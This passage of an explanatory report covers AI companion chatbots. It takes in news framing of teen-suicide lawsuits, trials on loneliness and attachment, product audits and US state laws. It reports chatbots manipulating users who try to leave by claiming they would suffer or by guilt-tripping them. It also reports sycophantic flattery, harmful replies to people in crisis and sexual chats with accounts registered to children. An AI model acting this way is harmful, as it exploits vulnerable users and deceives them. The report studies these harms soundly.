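Successful lawsuits may not produce lasting rules, however. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in late 2025, but filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Forty attorneys general warned in a court notice that a buyer could reverse that restriction, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company could also sell its stored conversations. By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to prevent that, according to TechSpot's *42 state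 attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

### How the headlines assigned blame

In the news articles that Chung and colleagues studied, reporters usually blamed the chatbot. Headlines about the Raines' lawsuit varied in how they handled blame. Bloomberg Law blamed nobody in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Ozimek (2025) included the accusation but attributed it to the lawsuit in *Lawsuit Blames ChatGPT for California Teen's Death*, as did 404 Media in *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. Ars Technica's headline, which Picciano (2025) reposted in *ChatGPT killed my son*, began with those words from a parent.

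Three months later, the headlines changed with the next filing. Bloomberg Law reported that ChatGPT was "Not to Blame" in OpenAI's view, and another outlet ran the headline *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. Both headlines were accurate, but someone who read only the August stories would have blamed a different culprit than someone who read only the November ones. A dozen or so headlines are too few to show how common each frame is, but they do show that five are in use and that each suggests a different remedy.

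| Frame | Who or what it blames | Remedy it suggests | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving parent | A company that reached a child without the parents knowing | Parental controls, alerts and limits for minors | Adults who died |
| Defective product | A company that released a product too soon | Damages, safety tests and redesign | Troubles that began before the chatbot |
| Lonely user | A shortage of people to confide in | More counseling, and chatbots that pass users on to a person | What the chatbot wrote |
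| "AI psychosis" | A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions | Less agreeable models and safeguards for all ages | Distressed users who have no delusions |
| Misuse | A user who broke the rules | Stricter enforcement of the terms of use | What the company knew |

Many stories combine two frames. The headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* begins with a lonely user and ends with a mother who is suing. PolitiFact gives more space to the reasons people turn to chatbots, including the cost of counseling, and quotes a psychotherapist on "mass scale emotional disclosures to systems that were never designed to be clinicians". The Irish Times column starts with one lonely boy, then claims there are "undoubtedly other Adam Raines out there", citing OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations showing possible suicidal planning or intent. But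 that figure counts people in distress, some of whom may have found the chatbot helpful.

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a medical diagnosis. Stories framed this way are often about adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, for instance, concerns a man who already had bipolar disorder. Age checks would not help him, so this framing points toward changing how the model responds to everyone.

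Lawyers and campaigners did much to frame the chatbot as a defective product. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the Raine case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, writes in its *Litigation Case Study* that it "drove vital messaging" on the chatbot's flattery, memory and humanlike manner when the family sued, and lists the news programs that featured its staff. The group is a moral entrepreneur in the neutral sense, and it has been unusually open about its role.

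The word "coach" is an example of how a lawsuit's language can spread. Tech Justice Law (2025), which represents the Raines alongside Edelson, said in a press release that ChatGPT had "coached" their son. The Associated Press used the same verb that day in a story that Fortune (2025) carried. Three weeks later Matthew Raine told a Senate hearing that a homework helper had become "a confidant and then a suicide coach", which Fortune (2025) also printed. By October 2026 Iowa was accusing ChatGPT of coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The word implies a purpose, which no one can establish from a log of replies.

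Parents have brought these stories into politics themselves. Garcia (2025) told the same hearing that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Center for Humane Technology says it still uses the Raines' story in its policy work, and their son now has legislation named after him, Adam's Law.

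## What studies show about harm and benefit from AI companions

Researchers can test how chatbots affect users in general by running randomized trials, in which chance decides who uses AI and how. If one group ends up lonelier than another, the difference in how they used AI is probably the reason.

The best evidence comes from six trials that lasted two to four weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants temporarily. Two trials compared a chatbot with another activity. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes one at the University of British Columbia, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes the other, which tested the companion app Replika.

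The other three mainly compared different versions of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that flatter their users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared warmer and colder versions of a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, varied the chatbot's voice and the topics people discussed.

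| Trial | People | Length | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, November 2026 | 625 | 2 weeks | Gave up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, May 2026 | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none |
| UBC, April 2026 | 296 | 2 weeks | Texted a chatbot, texted a fellow student or wrote a journal |
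| Kirk and colleagues, December 2025 | 2,028, plus 1,506 who chatted only once | 4 weeks | Talked to one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold to very warm |
| Guingrich and Graziano, September 2025 | 183 | 3 weeks | Chatted with Replika or played word games |
| Fang and colleagues, March 2025 | 981 | 4 weeks | Used ChatGPT by text or voice, on personal or other topics |

### Loneliness

None of these trials found that AI changed average loneliness by much. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day (β = −0.10). Two weeks after they had gone back to using AI, the estimated effect was −0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

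This result is surprising because 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, not company. Some said they had asked other people for help instead during the break. If the effect is real, it does not depend on a chatbot acting like a friend. But participants knew they had given up AI, and people who expect a break to do them good may report that it did. Meta's staff raised the same doubt about the company's study of people who left Facebook.

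In the Canadian trial, first-semester students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) explains that the researchers based the chatbot's replies on the science of relationships, so this was a fair test of it. But new students may be unusually keen to make friends, and many lonely people have no willing stranger to text.

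Three weeks of daily chats with Replika had no overall effect on users' loneliness or their relationships with other people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review article. A month after the trial, its word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

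In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness fell slightly in every group, and so did time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes may have had other causes. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possibilities. Participants asked to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (β = 0.03), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (β = −0.06).

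### Attachment and time with people

The trials found clearer effects on people's attachment. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations, to control how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

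People with a warm version of the chatbot felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in the future. Yet the warm versions lost some of their appeal, with people rating them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they no longer like much.

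This pattern of rising attachment and falling enjoyment appeared in 23% of participants. About one more person developed it for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The pattern is an early warning sign at most, since the trial did not show the serious damage to daily life that defines gaming disorder.

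The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The plausible range ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average effect over a month must be very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, so the political conversations may have helped a little.

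People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, at about 0.5 on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). Very warm versions put them off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the typical 2025 release came in at 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks with a flattering chatbot, people rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who had a neutral one (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people. They were probably less satisfied because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family, so ordinary conversation seemed less rewarding. The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. When another 500 people tried all three chatbot styles, 55% chose the flattering one.

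The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They also edited the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any validation. Most commercial chatbots probably fall between the trial's two chatbots, so switching between products would make less difference than the trial suggests.

Heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonelier, spent less time with people and depended more on the chatbot. This is the trial's most alarming result but also one of its weakest, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. By his parents' count, Adam Raine spent eight times as long on ChatGPT each day as that heaviest user in the month before he died.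 None of these trials tested use close to that level.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Surveys that follow the same people can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question, people who had started using chatbots more for company tended to become lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution.

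For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots heavily at the start did not have lower well-being a year later unless they had kept up their heavy use. Even then the link was tiny. If well-being were scored like IQ, someone who initially used the chatbots more than about five in six other users did would lose less than half a point through continued heavy use.

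Less time with people in person explained most of that link. This fits the fear that chatbots crowd out friends, but both measures came from the second survey, so it is unclear which came first. Someone who moves to a new city may see fewer people and then start talking to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users dropped out, and those who stayed may not be typical.

Surveys taken at one point in time give conflicting results about who is at risk. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which companion users had higher well-being, especially the lonely ones. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI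 use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, China, links using AI for company with less loneliness, but emotional dependence on it with more loneliness. Such contradictions are common when people choose whether to use a product.

The evidence on teenagers is thinner, although most of the public alarm is about them. The trials mostly recruited adults and university students. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on teenagers and found that most of it was surveys taken at one point in time. The studies it reviewed, many of them of young adults, tend to link emotional use of AI with depression and anxiety, but do not generally link its use for learning with poor mental health.

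The review describes a study that followed Chinese teenagers over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Nagata found the opposite for social media, where heavier use came before the symptoms. The study appears to be *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024). That paper was submitted in September 2023, so its data predate most of today's companion products, and the result may not hold for a chatbot that remembers a teenager's secrets and acts as a girlfriend.

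### Tests of the products

Researchers can test what a product does without knowing how it affects people over time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had an AI model play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

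The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI, 14% on Chai and zero on Flourish, a wellness app. The headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. It is harder to excuse the chatbots that claimed they would suffer if the user left, or those that described grabbing the user's arm.

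These replies keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages for those who got a polite farewell. Curiosity or anger kept people there, and the researchers found no sign of enjoyment. In a sample of the continued conversations, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

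An extra minute and a half is not a serious harm by itself, though it could add up for someone who talks to a companion every day. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A model trained on romantic fiction could produce these replies without instructions, so the audit does not show that any company wrote them on purpose. Flourish had none, which shows that a company can avoid them.

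Tests of how chatbots reply to people in crisis have had mixed results. In 2025, researchers at RAND, led by Ryan McBain, put each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions clinicians considered most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Single questions are also an easier test than long conversations, in which OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can weaken. Companion apps may do worse, since De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which they often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies to users who disclosed a crisis.

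Campaigners have run the best-known tests for sexual content. In 2025 ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American advocacy groups, had adults talk to Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours from accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups decided what to count, and their testers may have steered conversations in ways that most children would not. The total is a poor guide to what a typical child saw, but even a few such exchanges would show that the filters failed.

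### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has data on far more people than any of these researchers. The estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company gave the same figure for users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the shares into people. For suicidal planning or intent:

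800,000,000 × 0.15 ÷ 100 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in more than one group, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

These very large numbers count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. As with deaths among Dungeons and Dragons players, they should be compared with the number expected anyway. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had such a plan for five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15% of adults would have one in any given week. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many who are suicidal never mention it to a chatbot. Still, it shows that OpenAI's figure could be this high even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

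The detection system also makes mistakes. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for two thirds of the 0.15% of users flagged. The system must also miss some users it should flag.

Estimating harm requires knowing how ChatGPT replied and what the person did next. OpenAI published some information on the replies. In more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model met the company's own standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the results do not mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply. The outside clinicians OpenAI asked to rate replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

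### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies by De Freitas and others. Talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers as claiming this only "at the time scales of a day and a week". This finding is compatible with the Canadian trial, since a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

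Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a Chinese study in which severely lonely students became less lonely over five months of using Replika. People chosen for extreme loneliness often improve anyway, but the students who used the chatbot improved more than those who didn't. Companions may help very lonely people and do little for everyone else, which would explain why Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect.

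Many people also find it easier to confide in a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information at 68 out of 100. Confiding in one can be a relief, but it may also replace telling someone who could help. In an experiment with 592 adults, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more likely to feel they had talked about their problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

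Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. In a 2024 study led by Bethanie Maples at Stanford, 3% of 1,006 students who used Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, but as with the deaths in the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. The trials are too small to settle the question. They had about 7,000 participants in total, and a group that size would have about one suicide a year at the usual American rate.

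The evidence is better for chatbots designed for therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes their short-term relief of symptoms as fairly well supported. That evidence does not apply to companion apps, which mostly lack a treatment plan and clinical oversight.

### Which alleged harms have good evidence

In the table below, "shown" means trials or direct tests have found the harm, even if it is small or its frequency is unknown. "Plausible" means some evidence exists but other explanations remain. "Unsupported" means no good evidence exists for the claim as stated, though it may still be true.

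| Alleged harm | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps pressure users who try to leave | Shown | De Freitas and colleagues found this on five of six apps, though the delay in their experiment was short |
| Chatbots have had sexual conversations with accounts registered to children | Shown | Testers recorded it on Character.AI in 2025, but how many real children were affected is unknown |
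| Chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to people in crisis | Shown | Chat logs in lawsuits and OpenAI's own tests both contain failures |
| Warm chatbots make users more attached | Shown in adults | Kirk and colleagues found a modest effect and no measurable loss of health over a month |
| Flattering chatbots make real relationships less satisfying | Plausible | Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect in one trial, on a measure they had labeled exploratory |
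| Chatbots make people lonelier | Plausible | Zhao and colleagues found a small effect for general AI assistants, but the Replika trial found none |
| Chatbots replace time with other people | Plausible | Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found signs of this, but flattery did not reduce social time in the three-week trial |
| Chatbots trigger or worsen delusions | Plausible | Nagata and colleagues found mostly case reports, and people already at risk of psychosis use AI more heavily |
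| A chatbot contributed to a particular suicide | Plausible in some cases | The logs show harmful replies but not what would have happened without them |
| Companions damage the mental health of the typical teenage user | Unsupported | No trial has tested it, and in the Chinese study distress came before dependence |
| Chatbots have raised the overall number of suicides | Unsupported | The trials were far too small to measure deaths, and OpenAI's figures count distress from any cause |

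## The state laws on AI companions, and who shaped them

California passed its first law on AI companions in October 2025, before four of the six trials described above had published results. By September 1, 2026, twelve states had such laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). They are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York have since each added a second, stricter law, bringing the total to at least 14. Only three are in force: Hawaii's and the first laws in California and New York. The rest take effect in 2027.

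### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, most smart speakers, and video game characters that can only talk about the game.

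California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how a company advertises it. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the law as covering chatbots designed to meet social or emotional needs, which is narrower than the statute's wording.

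SB 243 protects adults as well as children. A company must tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images.

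Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts, like OpenAI's estimates, will measure how many users were in distress, whatever the cause.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It keeps the same definition of a companion chatbot but goes much further for users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Companies that allow children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, take steps to reduce them and publish a safety policy. They must also set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

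- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- Each session ends after an hour, and total use stops at two hours a day.

No trial has tested use close to two hours a day, so legislators had little research to guide them in choosing that number.

Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, using flattery "disproportionate to the context", and discouraging a child from taking breaks. If the company sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must also keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three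 years, which would preserve the main evidence in any later lawsuit.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but only if the child suffered real harm. If that harm was emotional, it must amount to serious emotional distress.

A company that keeps children out avoids nearly all of these duties and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Some companies may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to comply. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill because it might have led companies to do the same.

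Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the new rules don't start until July 1. For those six months, California will apparently have no break-reminder requirement and no specific rule on sexual images for minors who use companion chatbots.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes nearly every popular chatbot, but the law exempts some that cannot discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, such as customer service.

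New York's law forbids companies to offer minors any of 12 "unsafe AI companion features". Several resemble the California rules, including those on sexual content, self-harm and secrecy. Others would rule out a good deal of ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not offer a minor anything framed as a personal opinion, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or ask about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt. The attorney general can add more features to the list by regulation. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures, but New York's law has no defense for a company that took such measures and still offered a banned feature.

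One of the 12 features could make a chatbot less safe. A chatbot may not use anything a minor told it about mental health in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Read literally, this means that if a minor mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot cannot take them into account on Wednesday. Adam's Law also limits memory, but makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

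### Connecticut and the words "capable of"

Connecticut did not enact the rule its bill, SB 5, became known for, which would have banned a companion chatbot for minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot was "capable of" certain harmful behavior. An April analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described that test in earlier versions of the bill, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warned that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. The worry was reasonable because a language model can produce almost any text under some conditions. The California bill that Newsom vetoed had the same "capable of" wording.

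The signed law, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), dropped the earlier test, which depended on what a chatbot could conceivably do. Under the law, a company may offer a companion to someone it has reason to believe is a minor if it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the harmful behavior. Because the state will compare a company's efforts with those of its competitors, companies will help set the standard the state applies to them. Tobey and colleagues, who work at DLA Piper, were still describing the earlier test in September.

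The final law also narrowed the definition of a companion and removed families' right to sue. But it has one of the most precise rules in any state. Companies must try to stop a chatbot from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when a minor wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues have documented companion apps using some of these tactics.

Enforcement differs considerably among the four laws.

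| Law | In force | Who may sue | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Adam's Law, California | January 2027, with most duties from July | Public prosecutors, and families of children who suffer actual harm | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child for each violation; actual damages for families |
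| S9051B, New York | January 2027 | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and destruction of unlawfully obtained data |
| SB 5, Connecticut | January 2027 | The attorney general | Up to $5,000 per willful violation, under the state's general consumer law |

### What the states have in common

All 12 states require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, though they differ on how often. Washington, Georgia and Connecticut require a reminder at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). All 12 also require a procedure for recognizing users who mention suicide or self-harm and directing them to help. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

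Every state except Rhode Island now has extra rules for minors. These typically cover sexual content, emotional manipulation, reward schemes that prolong use, and tools for parents. Most apply only when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this when the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

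Several of the 12 states forbid companion chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's law also covers posing as dietitians and lawyers. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with separate laws on therapy chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont.

### Disclosure, content, design and age

The table below sorts the main provisions of the four laws by type, which affects how a court would judge them.

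| Type of rule | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice that the chatbot is not human | Repeated notices for children and a published safety policy | Left to the state's earlier law | Notice every hour for minors, every three hours for adults |
| Content | No suicide content for anyone, and no sexual images for known minors | No romance, claims of emotion or excessive flattery | No flattery, personal opinions, claims of emotion or sexual content | No romance, encouragement of self-harm or guilt about leaving |
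| Design | Break reminder every three hours | Memory and notifications off, and limits on time | No use of personal information from earlier sessions | Tools to manage screen time |
| Age assurance | None | Check every user's age or treat everyone as a child | Check ages before offering any unsafe feature | None, but a company must act if it has reason to believe a user is a minor |

The line between content and design is often unclear. New York's law calls all 12 items it prohibits "design features", but nine concern a chatbot's outputs. A judge could treat those nine as content rules despite the label and apply strict scrutiny. A requirement to turn off memory or notifications is easier to defend as a design rule because it applies whatever the chatbot says.

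Age assurance works differently in the two strictest states. California relies mainly on a signal from the phone or computer. From 2027, whoever sets up a device will enter the user's age, and the operating system will pass an age bracket to each app. Eichen and Leong explain that this often won't work for chatbots in a web browser, where companies will need another method. California's proposed regulations for these cases allow facial analysis or identity documents, but not a user's own statement of their age.

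New York also does not let companies rely on a user's stated age, unless the user says they are a minor. A company must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must then delete the information. In both states, adults will have to go through these checks to use the unrestricted version. The Supreme Court accepted this burden on adults for pornography sites in *Paxton*, but has not decided whether a state can impose it for conversation.

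### Parents and campaign groups

Adam Raine's parents publicly supported the law named after their son, calling it "a serious and much needed step forward" (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The bill passed 39 to 0 in the state Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul shared a letter at the New York signing from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot.

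Common Sense Media has had more influence on the wording than any other campaign group. It sponsored AB 1064, the California bill with the "capable of" test. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 amid heavy lobbying by technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Gavin Newsom Seeks to Rein in the AI Wild West*.

Early in 2026 the group joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety groups objected to the proposal and to how the partners had produced it, and wanted the legislature to handle the matter. The partners dropped the measure. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that SB 1119 and a companion bill were intended to build on the measure's framework. Adam's Law therefore grew partly out of a proposal backed by OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing.

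As the committee described it on July 1, the bill required annual audits, let families seek punitive damages, and gave researchers a way to study anonymized audit data. The final law requires audits only every two years, starting by 2029, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. It does not mention punitive damages or access for researchers. Business groups had complained about burdensome rules, and one had warned about the cost to startups, so they seem to have won some of what they wanted. But over the same weeks legislators also expanded the list of behavior forbidden to chatbots, which now includes romance.

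State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's bill with Common Sense Media and the office of Attorney General Letitia James, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, and it can also extend the law by regulation.

Campaigners also offer ready-made bills. The privacy group EPIC published a model law that treats chatbots as products, and EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* compares a harmful chatbot to "a charger that starts a fire". The model law would put into statute the defective-product argument used in the lawsuits.

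### Google and the carve-outs

Companies have worked on bills too. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All resembled a recent Oregon law, but with changes that favored companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service, an exemption that might have covered popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits by users, and some applied the rules for children only when a company was nearly certain of a user's age.

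Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but called Google "consistent on what they want to see". The official also objected that rules that depend on a user's age could push companies to collect more personal data.

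In September, National Public Radio gave the story national attention. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. The report featured Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta.

All six states except Arizona now have a companion law, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. According to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's law is the only one of the 12 with no exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses. Colorado's law requires age estimation.

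Google has also proposed restrictions. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends a federal law that would require chatbots to state that they are not sentient and to direct users who ask about self-harm to sources of help, and would ban game-like rewards for minors. These rules would affect Google's products too, but they are much milder than the laws in California and New York.

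### The case against the laws

In August 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to "protect the children" and urges policymakers to avoid "moral panic". Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warned that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with and would not make children much safer.

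However, Ambrose cites child suicides, shootings and radicalization as showing "a clear need" for effective rules. The report supports parental controls, standards for AI that offers professional services, and special handling of children's conversations about suicide. It opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits, bans for minors and what it calls scapegoating of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

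Adam's Law has the crisis procedures and parental controls that ITIF wants, but also the time limits and flattery rules that ITIF rejects. On age checks, ITIF and California differ partly in degree. ITIF would let parents mark a child's device with a signal that apps must respect, while California will collect an age for every user.

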